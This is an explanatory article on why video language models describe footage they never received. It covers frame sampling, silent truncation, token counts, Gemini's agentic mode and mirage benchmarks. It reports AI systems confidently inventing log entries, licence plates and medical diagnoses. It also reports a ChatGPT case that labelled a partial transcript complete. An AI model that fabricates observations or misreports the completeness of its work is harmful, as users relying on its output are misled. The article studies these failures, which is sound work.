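# How AI models invent the content of long videos they did not fully process

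## What it means for a model to describe video it did not process

A video language model takes images from a video, sometimes with the sound, and a written prompt, and answers in text. People use such models to summarise recordings, answer questions about them and write timestamped logs of events. The model usually works from a sample of still images. Sometimes the sample covers only the opening of the recording, and sometimes the model receives no images at all, but its answer may still describe the whole recording. Anything the answer says about the missing footage is a fabrication, meaning a statement about the video that nothing in the model's input supports.

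Take an invented example. A researcher films a four-year-old at play for 20 minutes, uploads the file and asks a video language model to log everything the child does, with times, up to the end of the recording. Somewhere on the way everything after the first 110 seconds drops out, and no error message appears. The model returns a log of 40 entries. It begins at 0:05, when the child sits down at a low table with some blocks, and ends at 19:40, when the child puts the blocks back in their box. Thirty-five of the entries concern footage that the model never received. (The length of the cut comes from an unconfirmed complaint by kokashcr, in *Gemini 2.5 Pro (vertex ai) only uses first 110s of video input*, a thread on Google's developer forum where the replies reported no such fault.)

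### Frames, tokens and the context window

Cameras commonly record video at 25 or 30 still images, or frames, per second, but a model normally receives far fewer. Google's *Video understanding*, a developer guide for its Gemini models, gives a default of one frame per second, or 1,200 frames for a 20-minute recording. The guide warns that fast action can lose detail at this rate. If a child passes a block from one hand to the other between two sampled frames, the model receives one frame with the block in the left hand and the next with it in the right, and has to infer the pass.

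Language models process their input in small units called tokens. According to Google, a text token can be a single character, a whole word or part of a long word, and is equivalent to about four characters. Gemini also converts video into tokens, using 66 for each frame at low resolution and 258 otherwise, plus 32 for each second of sound.

The context window is the limit on how many tokens a model can work with at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes it as all the text that a model can refer to while it writes an answer, including the answer itself, and likens it to a working memory, separate from the material the model learned from in training. In a video language model the frames sit in this window alongside the prompt. Footage that never enters the window can have no influence on the answer. (Some newer Gemini models can also fetch stretches of a video on demand while they work,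 but a stretch that the model does not fetch is just as absent.)

The child's whole 20-minute recording, including the missing 18 minutes, would have fit in the larger Gemini context windows, which hold a million tokens. By Google's figures, video takes roughly 100 tokens per second in low resolution or 300 in high, so 20 minutes take about 120,000 or 360,000 tokens. In a case like this one, something other than the recording's length would have to be at fault.

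Coverage is the part of a recording's running time from which the model received any frames or sound. In the example it is 110 seconds out of 1,200, or about 9 per cent, although the times in the log span nearly the whole recording. A reader cannot work out the coverage from the log alone.

### Four kinds of error

A log like this can misdescribe an event that the model processed, leave an event out, put a real event at the wrong time, or include an event for which the model had no evidence. Here are five moments from the invented recording.

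| Entry in the log | What happened in the room | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0:35, child throws a block to an adult | At 0:35 the child hands the block over | Misreading |
| No entry | At 0:58 the child drops a cup | Omission |
| 1:10, child knocks the tower down | The tower falls at 1:41 | Wrong time |
| 9:35, child feeds a toy horse from the cup | The child is lying under the table with a torch | Fabrication |
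| 19:40, child puts the blocks back in the box | The child does exactly this at 19:40 | Fabrication that happens to be true |

The throw, the dropped cup and the fall of the tower all occur in the 110 seconds of video that the model received, so a second attempt with more frames per second or a sharper image might correct the model's errors about them. No second attempt on the same 110 seconds can correct its description of 9:35, because they include nothing from that minute.

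Whether a log omits anything depends on whether it is compared with the recording or with what the model received. A log that stopped at 1:50 could include everything the model received, and it would be an accurate account of that evidence if it ended by noting that no footage followed. It would still leave out more than 18 minutes of the recorded play, so the fabricated log looks more thorough.

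It can also be hard to tell a misplaced event from a fabricated one. If the log lists the tower falling at 12:20 but has no such entry near 1:41, the model most likely recorded a real event at the wrong time. If the log lists a fall at both 1:41 and 12:20, the second entry is an addition that the model may have patterned on the first. Checking the footage is the only way to tell whether the child built and toppled a second tower.

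Someone who reads only the log cannot make any of these distinctions. The entries for 0:05 and 9:35 have the same form and the same amount of detail, and both describe things that children ordinarily do. The exact times are not evidence of observation either, because the model generates timestamps as it generates any other text and can do so without a frame. For still images, *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a description of an image the model was never given cannot be distinguished from ordinary visual reasoning by reading the description alone.

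Spot checks tend to start at the beginning of the video, which can make matters worse. The researcher compares the first minute with the footage, finds it mostly right and trusts the rest. An unconfirmed post on Google's forum, *Gemini 2.0 Flash Video Undestanding Issues*, describes a log with good timecodes for the first few minutes and invented ones afterwards. Getting the same entry when the request is run again is also weak evidence that the entry is accurate. *Hallucination Risk Evaluation Framework for Question-Answering in Video-Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can give a stable answer without using the decisive evidence.

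### Distortion and fabrication

Researchers usually call plausible but wrong output of this kind hallucination. *Distorted or Fabricated?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work up to January 2026, divides video hallucinations into two types. In dynamic distortion, the model identifies the people and objects correctly but gets what happens over time wrong. It may reverse the order of events, stretch or shorten them, miscount repetitions, or merge two people or two scenes into one. In content fabrication, the output has no basis in the images. Often it comes from a prior, an association learned in training rather than evidence from the video. For example, the model may report cooking because the scene is a kitchen, or report the action people usually perform with an object because the object is visible. Fabricated content can also come from the soundtrack, as when music leads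 the model to describe a dancer who does not appear in the images.

The two types of error differ in whether there is visual evidence for the claim. Huang and colleagues give the example output "The person is STANDING UP". If the video shows someone moving between sitting and standing and the model has, say, reversed the movement, the error is dynamic distortion. If no such movement is visible, the error is content fabrication. For streaming video, where evidence is still arriving, they check each claim separately against the stretch of time it concerns. A single log can therefore contain both types. The toy horse is a fabrication, and the early fall of the tower is a distortion. The throw at 0:35 is also a distortion, because the block's movement to the adult was visible but the model got it wrong.

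The survey's scheme does not cover every error. It would exclude calling a red block blue, because models already make that kind of error with still images and the survey includes only errors specific to video. It also excludes the dropped cup, which the model did not mention, because the definition applies only to what a model writes. *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?* (2026) instead sorts errors by subject, separating the existence, number and position of things from actions, order and camera movement. It would class both the throw and the toy horse as errors about an action, although the model had frames of one moment and none of the other. For truncated video (video that has lost everything after some point), asking what evidence the model had is much more useful than sorting errors by subject.

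The survey's definition of hallucination fits the example less well than its decision rule does. Huang and colleagues define a video hallucination as fluent, plausible text that contradicts the observable evidence in the input video. "Input video" could mean the file the researcher uploaded or the 110 seconds that reached the model. If it means the file, the toy horse counts as a hallucination because it contradicts the evidence, but the blocks going back into their box do not because they match it. If it means the 110 seconds, neither entry counts, because the model received no evidence about those minutes. The decision rule would catch both entries if it were applied to what the model received, but the survey uses it only to sort outputs that already count as hallucinations.

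Definitions elsewhere differ on this point. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), a benchmark for descriptions of still images, has annotation rules that generally count new factual claims as hallucinations if nobody can verify them from the image. One example is the claim that a generic tropical beach is in Thailand, even though it may be true. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) includes two sets of instructions for automated judges of text answers. Under the first, any claim that the reference answer does not support is a hallucination. Under the second, the judge must find a contradiction or a specific detail that is verifiably false. If the reference were a description of the first 110 seconds, all 35 later entries would be hallucinations under the first set, but under the second, their absence from the reference would not be enough to make them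 so.

When a model never received the footage, whether the footage supports its description is a better test than whether the description is correct. A researcher who relies on the log needs to know whether each entry has that support, because a true entry without it gives no reason to trust the next one. *Beneath the Scores* (Gong, Sun and Liu, 2026) tested three video systems with public weights and found that between 42 and 65 per cent of their correct answers were not supported by the video. An automated checker judged support, so the range is only as reliable as that checker. The range also applies to answers to set questions, where a guess has a fair chance of being right, rather than to free-running logs.

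Of the 19 benchmarks that Huang and colleagues list in their survey, only four include videos longer than five minutes, and one more deals with streaming video. The other 14 use shorter clips, so applying their results to a 20-minute recording is an inference.

### Confabulation

Confabulation, another word for fabrication, comes from neurology. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, a review of memory research, traces it to Korsakoff's accounts of amnesic patients and credits Bonhoeffer with distinguishing, in 1901, a form that fills a gap in memory. *Stranger than Fiction* describes Henry, a patient whose frontal brain damage impaired his memory. Henry correctly says that he is married with four children. Asked how long he has been married, he says four months, but it has been 30 years. Asked how he can then have four children, he says they are adopted, which is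 also false. He believes what he is saying, and his answers are reasonable guesses given what he still knows.

This sincerity is part of the clinical meaning of confabulation. Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015), in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, define confabulations as statements or actions that are unintentionally at odds with the patient's past, present or future situation. Most are ordinary, and tend to be habits or repeated events that the patient mistakes for one particular occasion. In the studies they review, bizarre or fantastic confabulations made up less than 5 per cent. A patient known as MG, waiting for a scan, told the radiologist that he had come to the hospital with a friend, and that the friend's neurologist had noticed that MG had problems too and sent him along. There was no friend, but the radiologist suspected nothing,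 having no knowledge of MG's situation to compare the story with. A person who has the log but not the recording similarly has little to compare the log with.

Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argue that "confabulation" suits language models better than "hallucination", because a hallucination is a sensory experience without a stimulus and language models have no sensory experiences. Confabulation implies neither perception nor an intention to deceive, though they concede that fewer people know the word. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, agree about text models but limit the comparison to observable behaviour, in that both patients and models fill gaps with something coherent. They stress that the mechanisms differ, since a patient has a damaged memory, whereas a language model generates likely continuations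 from patterns in its training data. They think "hallucination" fits speech recognition better, because there a system turns a real signal into the wrong words. By the same reasoning, the misread throw at 0:35 is closer to a hallucination, and the toy horse is closer to a confabulation.

The model in the example could have produced its log without aiming to mislead. The prompt was for a log up to the end of the recording, and the opening showed a child with blocks, so a model that continues the log in a likely way will describe likely play. "Fabrication" suggests deceit in everyday English, but it does not here.

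Some AI researchers use "confabulation" more narrowly. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses the term only for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that determines the random choices a model makes when generating output. This definition excludes an invented event that appears identically in every run, as well as the correct entry at 19:40.

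*A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* (Bernecker, 2017) argues that a confabulation can be true. Its example is a hypochondriac who seems to remember having had thyroid cancer, with little or no evidence for it, and who really did have it, though no doctor ever detected it. On Bernecker's account, this accurate memory is still a confabulation because it lacks the right causal history. A genuine memory depends on the earlier experience, so a different experience would have left a different memory. The entry at 19:40 likewise does not depend on what the child did in the last minute. If the child had spent that minute asleep on the floor, the model would have received the same 110 seconds and had the same grounds for writing that the blocks went back in their box.

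## How much of a video reaches the model

A video goes through upload, decoding, frame sampling and conversion to tokens before it enters the model's context window. Footage can be lost at any of these steps. Some losses end the request with an error message, but others go unreported, and the model answers from whatever footage is left.

### From the file to the context window

When an upload fails, the failure is usually visible. Google accepts files of up to 20 GB from paying Gemini developers and 2 GB from others. Its API, which other programs use to send requests to the model, reports whether an uploaded file is still processing, is ready or has failed. A program that checks this status can stop before asking for a log if the file isn't ready. But a file marked ready can still be incomplete. If an editing program exported only the first two minutes of the child's play session, the upload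 would succeed, and nothing in the file would show that there had been more.

Decoding turns the compressed file back into still images, or frames. A compressed video stores most frames only as differences from the frames around them, so damage at one point can spoil the frames that follow. Some decoders skip the damaged part, while others stop and pass on only the frames they have already decoded. The file's header may still give the running time as 20 minutes. A decoder that stops early is one possible cause of truncation, though neither of the users who reported truncation in Gemini traced it to the decoder.

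Frame sampling then discards most of the frames the decoder produced. At one frame per second, Gemini receives one in every 30 frames from an ordinary camera, and no warning appears because the system is working as designed. Developers can change the rate, and they can set start and end times to send the model only part of the video. An end time of 110 seconds left over from an earlier test would cut off the play session just as a fault would.

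The audio also loses detail. According to Google, Gemini processes it as a single channel at 1 Kbps, which removes any difference between left and right. But the audio continues between the sampled frames, so a cup that hits the floor between two frames may still be audible.

Frames can shrink when they are converted to tokens. Gemini's low-resolution setting uses fewer tokens but loses small text and objects. Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide to image input for its Claude models, describes automatic downscaling of large images. A frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels becomes 1456 by 819 on the models with the lower resolution limit. Developers can choose to receive an error instead. According to the same guide, Claude uses only the first frame of an animated image, so someone who converted a short recording to an animated GIF would be asking about a single still.

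The last limit is the context window. Google says a million-token window can hold at most three hours of low-resolution video or one hour of high-resolution video. At the published token rates, either fills roughly the whole window, leaving hardly any room for the prompt and the answer. Software can reject an oversized video or shorten it to fit. Rejection delays the user, but shortening the video without a message produces the kind of truncated input that led to the invented log.

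A model can also lose access to a video after giving a good first answer. In one way of using Gemini, the developer's program resends the conversation with each new question. Google warns that if the program leaves out certain steps from the earlier response, the model loses the video context, but the API returns no error. A researcher could get a good description of the play session, then ask what happened at 9:35 and receive an answer that the model wrote without the video.

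Some of these losses can be detected from the input token count that the API returns with each answer. At low resolution, the first 110 seconds of the play session should take about 11,000 tokens, and the whole session about 120,000. A count near 11,000 would be strong evidence that the video was cut short, but one near 120,000 would be weaker evidence that all was well, since it would not show that the model had used the later frames in its answer.

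### A fixed rate or a fixed number of frames

At a fixed sampling rate, a longer video gives more frames, but the gap between them stays the same. Gemini samples one frame per second by default, so a two-minute clip gives 120 frames and an hour gives 3,600. Amazon's Nova models also start from one frame per second, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division.

Other systems spread a fixed number of frames over the whole video. Many research models do this because every video then uses the same number of tokens. With 32 frames, the gap between frames is less than two seconds in a one-minute clip, just under 40 seconds in a 20-minute recording, and nearly two minutes in an hour-long one. A model that does well on one-minute clips may do much worse on an hour of similar footage because it receives a much smaller share of it.

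The same arithmetic applies when developers extract frames themselves and send them to a model as still images. Anthropic allows up to 600 images per API request, or 100 for models with a 200,000-token context window, and 20 per message on claude.ai. OpenAI allows up to 1,500 per API request. The context window can impose a lower limit. A 1920 by 1080 pixel frame uses 2,691 tokens on Anthropic's high-resolution models, so 600 of them would take about 1.6 million tokens, more than a one-million-token window can hold.

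### The chance of missing an event

Suppose the frames are *g* seconds apart and an event lasts *d* seconds, where *d* is less than *g*. The sample misses the event if the event begins after one frame and ends before the next, which means it must begin within the first *g* − *d* seconds of the gap. If the event is equally likely to begin at any moment in the gap, the chance of missing it is (*g* − *d*)/*g*. If the event lasts at least *g* seconds, at least one frame always lands on it.

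With 32 frames spread evenly over an hour, the frames are 112.5 seconds apart, and the chance of missing a 5-second event is 1 − 5/112.5, or about 96 per cent. The table gives the same calculation for several sample sizes.

| Frames in the sample | Gap over 20 minutes | 5-second event missed | Gap over an hour | 5-second event missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0.8 s | 0% | 2.4 s | 0% |
| 600 | 2 s | 0% | 6 s | 17% |
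| 100 | 12 s | 58% | 36 s | 86% |
| 32 | 37.5 s | 87% | 112.5 s | 96% |
| 20 | 60 s | 92% | 180 s | 97% |

Gemini's default rate of one frame per second would catch every 5-second event, but many actions are much shorter. It would miss half of all events that last half a second and 80 per cent of those that last a fifth of a second, which is enough time for a child to drop a cup or snatch a block.

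Sampling can miss even repeated behaviour. If a child does something for 5 seconds ten times in an hour, at unrelated moments, a sample of 32 frames still has about a 63 per cent chance of missing all ten. A log based on that sample could leave the behaviour out.

The formula can also overestimate what the model catches, because it counts an event as caught if a single frame lands on it. One frame of a hand on a block does not show whether the child is picking the block up or putting it down. Showing a change normally takes at least two frames from the event. If an event lasts between one and two gaps, the chance that it gets a second frame is *d*/*g* − 1. At one frame per second, a movement of 1.5 seconds gets two frames half the time. With 32 frames over an hour, an event would have to last 225 seconds, nearly four minutes, to be sure of getting two frames.

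The placement of the frames can matter as much as their number. Suppose a model receives 110 frames from the 20-minute play session. If they come from the first 110 seconds, at one per second, the model has a detailed record of the opening but misses about 91 per cent of 5-second events spread evenly over the session. If the same 110 frames cover the whole session, they are about 11 seconds apart and miss 54 per cent of those events. The spread sample is better for outlining the session, but the truncated one is better for working out how the tower fell, if it fell in the first 110 seconds.

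Truncation leaves the model with nothing past the cut. A spread sample gives it a frame on either side of each gap, and the model may fill the gap with a likely action. If one frame shows a standing tower and the next shows blocks on the floor, it is reasonable to infer that the tower fell, but that a child knocked it down is a guess. Checking whether the model received anything from the last minute would catch truncation, but not the events missing between the frames of a spread sample.

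### Gemini's agentic mode

The sampling described so far follows a rule set in advance, which Google calls static processing. In September 2026, Google introduced an alternative, agentic video understanding, in which the model chooses what to load as it works. According to *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026), the model starts from the user's question and calls an internal tool to load a stretch of the video as frames, sound or transcript. It can then load another stretch, or reload the same one at a higher frame rate, until it has enough to answer. Google adds that the model checks transcripts first and then loads the visual segments that seem relevant.

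This can solve the problem of short events. A model that finds a likely moment can inspect it at many frames per second, which would take far too much compute for a whole recording. The method depends on the model finding the right moment. A lecture transcript is a good index, but a transcript of a four-year-old playing alone may be nearly empty. If the child is silent under the table at 9:35, the transcript contains little that would lead the model to load that minute.

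Doshi and Lučić of Google DeepMind report up to 88 per cent fewer tokens, up to 66 per cent lower costs and up to 7 per cent better accuracy than with static processing. These are Google's own best-case figures. PPC Land, a trade publication, notes that Google did not publish costs for each benchmark, so buyers cannot reconstruct the savings. It suggests that costs may fall less than token use because the loop adds reasoning steps, whose output customers pay for.

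Most of the token reduction comes from footage that the model does not load. For the 20-minute play session, an 88 per cent reduction would leave about 14,400 of the 120,000 tokens. At the static low-resolution rate, that covers less than two and a half minutes of frames and sound. The model could cover more of the session with transcripts or widely spaced frames, but it could not inspect all of it at one frame per second. Loading so little is sensible when the question is where the child put the red block, but it is poorly suited to a request to log everything the child does.

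In September 2026, Google recommended agentic mode as the general starting point, and static processing for quick questions about short clips or for precision across an entire clip. A newer version of its guide, which also covers Gemini 4 Argon, recommends static processing for broad summaries where the entire recording is relevant. It reserves agentic mode for long videos and for questions about particular moments or topics. Static processing is still the default, so developers have to switch agentic mode on. Doshi and Lučić announced plans to bring agentic mode to the Gemini app and to a question-answering feature on YouTube.

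In agentic mode, the API's response lists the loading steps alongside the answer, but the documented examples do not contain enough information to show which parts of the video the model loaded. In the September version, each loading request has an identifier, which is repeated in its result. The example does not give start or end times, or show whether the model loaded frames, sound or text. The example in the newer version also lacks time ranges. It labels each step as a media-processing call or a response and attaches a signature, a string of characters that means nothing to a human reader.

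The list shows that the model loaded something and how many times, but not whether any of those loads included 9:35. The examples also include short summaries of the model's reasoning, such as a note that it is loading frames to check the content of some slides. These notes may be accurate, but the model wrote them, so they are weaker evidence than a time range recorded by the loading tool would be.

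The response also includes the number of tokens that the model loaded through the tool. A very low number for a long video would show that the model never received most of the footage as frames. A higher number is difficult to interpret, because the model can change the frame rate and resolution partway through, and ten seconds of close inspection can use as many tokens as several minutes of ordinary sampling. Static processing is easier to audit because, if it works as documented, anyone can calculate from the settings which seconds of the video the model received.

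### What ChatGPT and Claude do with a video

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ* says that users can attach video files and that ChatGPT may use tools to analyse them. However, it "may not analyze the entire video" or interpret the audio accurately. The FAQ does not explain how those tools select frames, so users cannot calculate in advance how much of a video ChatGPT will analyse, as they could with Gemini's static mode.

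Video support also varies by platform, upload method and account. In *Add native MP4/video analysis to ChatGPT*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user reports that screen recordings uploaded successfully until 17 August 2026 but no longer did by 21 August. A 12 MB file and a two-second clip both failed, while screenshots in the same conversation went through. This report is also unconfirmed. The failure it describes is much safer than silent truncation because ChatGPT displayed the message "Upload failed".

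*ChatGPT accetta i file audio*, an article on the Italian technology news site Punto Informatico, describes an attempt to transcribe a recorded 15-minute interview. ChatGPT asked for the recording in two files, then returned a transcript that it labelled complete but that covered only one of them. It produced both parts in the right order only after the user pointed out the problem and asked for further corrections. This is a single case, and it involves audio rather than video. The missing part was also left out rather than invented, so anyone who knew the interview could notice the gap.

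OpenAI's and Anthropic's guides to image input cover still images, so a developer who wants either company's model to describe a video this way has to extract the frames first. This is extra work, but it has an advantage over Gemini's agentic mode because the developer's program can save the time of every frame it sends, leaving an exact record of what the model was given.

Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude* lists documents and still images, but not video, among the file types supported in Claude's chat product. Punto Informatico's *Claude di Anthropic impara nuove competenze dai video* reports that Anthropic has since added a recording feature to Claude Cowork, a product for delegating computer tasks. From July 2026, users could record their screen while talking through a task, and Claude would turn the recording into a procedure it could repeat. The article does not explain how much of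 the recording Claude receives as images and how much it takes from the narration.

When a user gives a model a link to a video, the model may receive text from the web page but none of the video's frames. Gemini's API accepts links to public YouTube videos as video input, but with other systems it can be hard to tell what the model received. Tom's Hardware Italia's *OpenAI potenzia Atlas con agenti e automazione AI* reports that users of ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, had noticed a "Timestamps" button on YouTube videos in January 2026. The article presents the button as a sign that the underlying model can process video, but the model could produce timestamps from a transcript with times, without receiving any frames.

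### Two reports of truncated video

Two users reported in 2025 that Gemini had covered only the beginning of their videos. Nobody has confirmed either report in its thread, and both concern Gemini 2.5 and older models, so they don't show how often current models lose footage.

In the first case, the user kokashcr reported that a 25-minute video was cut off at 110 seconds on Vertex AI, Google's platform for business developers. The same file worked in AI Studio, a separate Google tool for trying out models. The user then got the same result on Vertex AI with an 8-minute YouTube video, and reported that other videos of various lengths also stopped at 110 seconds. An experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and two experimental Gemini 2.0 models stopped at the same point, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash handled the video correctly. The user had not reached the token limit.

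A forum respondent tried a 50-minute video and later a 12-minute one, and both worked. This is evidence against a general limit in the service, but a fault could still have affected only some accounts, regions or times. The stopping point was the same for videos of different lengths, which suggests a fixed setting or a fault in how the platform passed video to certain models. The content of the videos probably doesn't explain it.

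The second report, *Issues with gemni video analysis*, concerns a video of 2,190 seconds (36 and a half minutes) that began with instructions for setting up recording software and went on to a lecture on music production. Gemini 2.5 Pro covered about 138 seconds (roughly 6 per cent), Gemini 2.5 Flash about 1,000 seconds (46 per cent) and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite about 6 minutes (16 per cent). All three models described only the software instructions. The user had varied the time limit, the maximum response size and the number of thumbnails requested, and concluded that Gemini had an undocumented limit on video length.

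The figures do not fit a single limit very well. If the service had cut the file to a fixed length before passing it on, all three models should have stopped at about the same point. Separate limits for each model could explain the result, but a model could also receive the whole video and stop writing early, or write at length about the opening and neglect the rest.

Both users judged coverage from what the models wrote, so this second explanation remains possible. The input token count would have helped to decide between the two explanations. At the current low-resolution rate, the whole file would come to about 219,000 tokens and the first 138 seconds to about 14,000. A count near 219,000 would suggest that the footage had reached the model and that the fault lay in the answer.

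In both reports, Gemini's account of the video stopped early, and neither user describes it inventing scenes after the cutoff. The early stop gave each user a reason to suspect missing footage, which a log with invented timecodes would not have done.

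## What models say when no video arrives

A video can also fail to reach the model, for example when a program sends the prompt but drops the attached file. Every visual detail that the prompt did not supply is then a fabrication, whereas with a truncated recording someone has to find the cutoff before they can tell which log entries the model invented.

Most of the evidence on this case comes from still images. In the central study, released in March 2026, Asadi and colleagues at Stanford University use "mirage" for a confident description of an image that the model never received, and reserve "hallucination" for unfounded details about an input that does exist. By their definitions, a model that watches the play session and miscounts the blocks has hallucinated, while one that counts blocks without any video has produced a mirage. The truncated play session falls somewhere between the two,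 because the model received a video but not the minutes it described.

### Phantom-0

To measure how often mirages happen, Asadi and colleagues wrote a test called Phantom-0. It has 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories, on subjects such as chest X-rays, birds, licence plates, circuit diagrams and crowds. Every question is about an image that the model isn't given. The models they tested included OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers gave the models no other instructions, except that they added "Answer based on the image." to questions that also made sense without an image, such as one about the phase of the moon.

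GPT-5 then checked each answer for any mention of a missing image or any sign of uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of answers with neither. Every model's rate averaged above 60 per cent across the categories.

The invented details could be very specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported the number BYR 3342 on a Texas licence plate and a count of 98 people in a crowd. Asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with the features a textbook would list. One model identified a missing celestial object as Saturn, another identified it as Mars, and a third as the Moon. Anyone who compared these answers would suspect a problem, but most people use one model at a time.

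The inventions also leaned toward disease. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each, changing only the random seed. "Normal" and replies with no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered them. Some of the frequent diagnoses, including a type of heart attack and melanoma, would call for urgent treatment.

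Ordinary prompt wording made mirages more common. Evaluators often add an instruction like "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data." With it, most of the models had mirage rates between 90 and 100 per cent. The instruction presupposes that visual evidence exists, as does a request to log only what the child can be seen doing. A line stating that the message had one attachment also raised the rates sharply. The companies' chat products detected missing images more often than their APIs did, but the same line largely removed that advantage. Software could easily add such a line if it counted the file the user selected without checking that it arrived.

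The mirage rate is a rough measure because the judge is instructed to check whether an answer mentions a missing image or expresses doubt, but not whether it describes anything. A refusal to diagnose a skin lesion for safety reasons would therefore count as a mirage if it didn't mention the image, while a wholly invented scene would not count if the model added that it was not quite sure.

The rates for individual models differ between secondary sources. Lesson notes from the University of Virginia give 81 per cent for GPT-5.1, 86 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 90.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An unsigned blog post, *AI Can Pass Visual Tests With Its Eyes Closed* (2026), gives 93.5 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 43 per cent for the older GPT-4.1. The GPT-5.1 figures may differ because of different prompts or reasoning settings. The gap between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 fits a remark by Asadi and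 colleagues that newer versions of a model can have higher rates than older ones.

Phantom-0 contains no video questions, so applying its results to video is an inference. In both cases, the prompt assumes a visual input and the model has only the prompt to work from. But a Phantom-0 question usually needs only one answer, so the results don't show whether a model would keep inventing until it had the dozens of entries, in a believable order, that a log of a 20-minute recording needs.

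### Tests of later models

Newer models have replaced all of those in the Stanford study. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, including the later Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K3. Unlike Phantom-0, their test always gives the model an image. It pairs each question in turn with the right image, a wrong image from the same field, a wrong image from another field, and a black image. One of the ten sets of questions comes from Video-MMMU, a benchmark about academic videos.

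The mirage rates in this study understate how often models produce mirages when the image is blank or wrong. Miah and colleagues divide the number of mirages by all requests, including the quarter that came with the right image, so a model that never noticed a problem would have a rate of 75 per cent. Multiplying a reported rate by 4/3 gives the rate for blank and wrong images.

| Model | Mirages as a share of all requests | Mirages as a share of blank and wrong images |
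|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57.3% | 76% |
| Kimi-K3 | 68.9% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.6% | 97% |

These rates are not directly comparable with those from Phantom-0, because a wrong image may be harder to detect than a missing one. The judge, GPT-4o mini, checked only for expressions of uncertainty, so an accurate description of the wrong image could have counted as a mirage.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter judge. The judge received a caption of the image shown to the model, and it did not count an answer as a mirage if the answer pointed out the mismatch or described what was really there. Before the extra training that the paper tests, ten models with public weights still produced mirages on 45 to 88 per cent of blank and wrong images. Most of the ten are much smaller than the commercial models, so the result is better evidence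 that the behaviour is widespread than of how often it occurs in any commercial product.

### The mirage score

The mirage rate counts confident answers, whether or not they are right. To find out how often such answers are right, Asadi and colleagues ran existing benchmarks without their images or videos and calculated a mirage score:

mirage score = (accuracy without the visual input ÷ accuracy with it) × 100%

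For example, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 829 of the 1,730 questions (47.9 per cent) in MMMU-Pro, a set of academic questions about images, without seeing the images. With the images it scored 76.0 per cent, so its mirage score was 63 per cent.

The study tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks. Three use medical and microscope images. The others are MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME, which has 2,700 multiple-choice questions about videos of sport, films, daily life and other subjects. On average, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy without the visual input. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99 per cent, with the medical ones at the upper end. The values for the two video benchmarks appear only in a chart. Both fall within this range, probably in its lower part because neither benchmark is medical.

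Several features of the set-up could have raised the mirage scores for video. The models received at most 50 frames from each video, or one every 72 seconds for an hour-long recording. More frames might have improved their accuracy with the video, which would have lowered the mirage scores. The prompts also named the benchmark. In a separate check, naming the benchmark raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on two of the other sets, which suggests that the model had learned something about those sets in training. Lucky guesses also raise the score. A model that guessed at random among four options without the video would be right about 25 per cent of the time, so if it scored 80 per cent with the video, its mirage score would be 31 per cent.

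One of the paper's stronger claims does not match its own numbers. Asadi and colleagues state that for every model on every benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them, which would put every mirage score above 50 per cent. But elsewhere they report that Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 of 1,042 questions correctly without images on MicroVQA, the microscope benchmark. Its accuracy was therefore 32.1 per cent without images, compared with 68.8 per cent with them, which gives a mirage score of 47 per cent. The same calculation gives 49 per cent on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of expert medical questions. The counts may come from a different run, but they make it doubtful that the claim holds for every model on every benchmark.

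The score without images also doesn't show how much a model relies on images when it has them. The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw* reports that the image contributed only the remaining 20 to 30 per cent of performance. But a model might use the image when it has one and fall back on the question's wording when it does not, with the same accuracy either way. Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models never use images.

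*AI Can Pass Visual Tests With Its Eyes Closed* argues that the high scores reflect flaws in the benchmarks rather than the models' ability to see. The post traces the problem back to 2016, and cites a 2017 test in which a model with no access to the images answered 67 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly. This is a good objection to the mirage score, since a question that gives away its answer is a poor test of vision. It has much less force against Phantom-0, where Gemini 3 Pro made up a licence plate, because inventing a plate is an error however well the question is written.

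A high mirage score also gives little indication of how readily a model would fabricate a scene log, such as 40 invented entries about a child with blocks. In a multiple-choice test, the question and its four options already describe most of the situation, and the model only has to pick a letter.

### Black screens in place of video

The closest evidence on video comes from *Accuracy Without Grounding* (Lee, 2026), which replaced every frame with a black screen and left the questions unchanged. On 600 questions from Video-MME, accuracy fell by 24, 25 and 31 percentage points for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. One of them, Qwen2-VL-7B, scored about 61 per cent with the real video, so a fall of 24 points leaves 37 per cent, which would be a mirage score of about 60 per cent. For four models that Lee tested through APIs, the fall ranged from 2.5 to 31.5 points. A fall of 2.5 points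 means the real video hardly helped, either because the model guessed well or because it made poor use of the frames.

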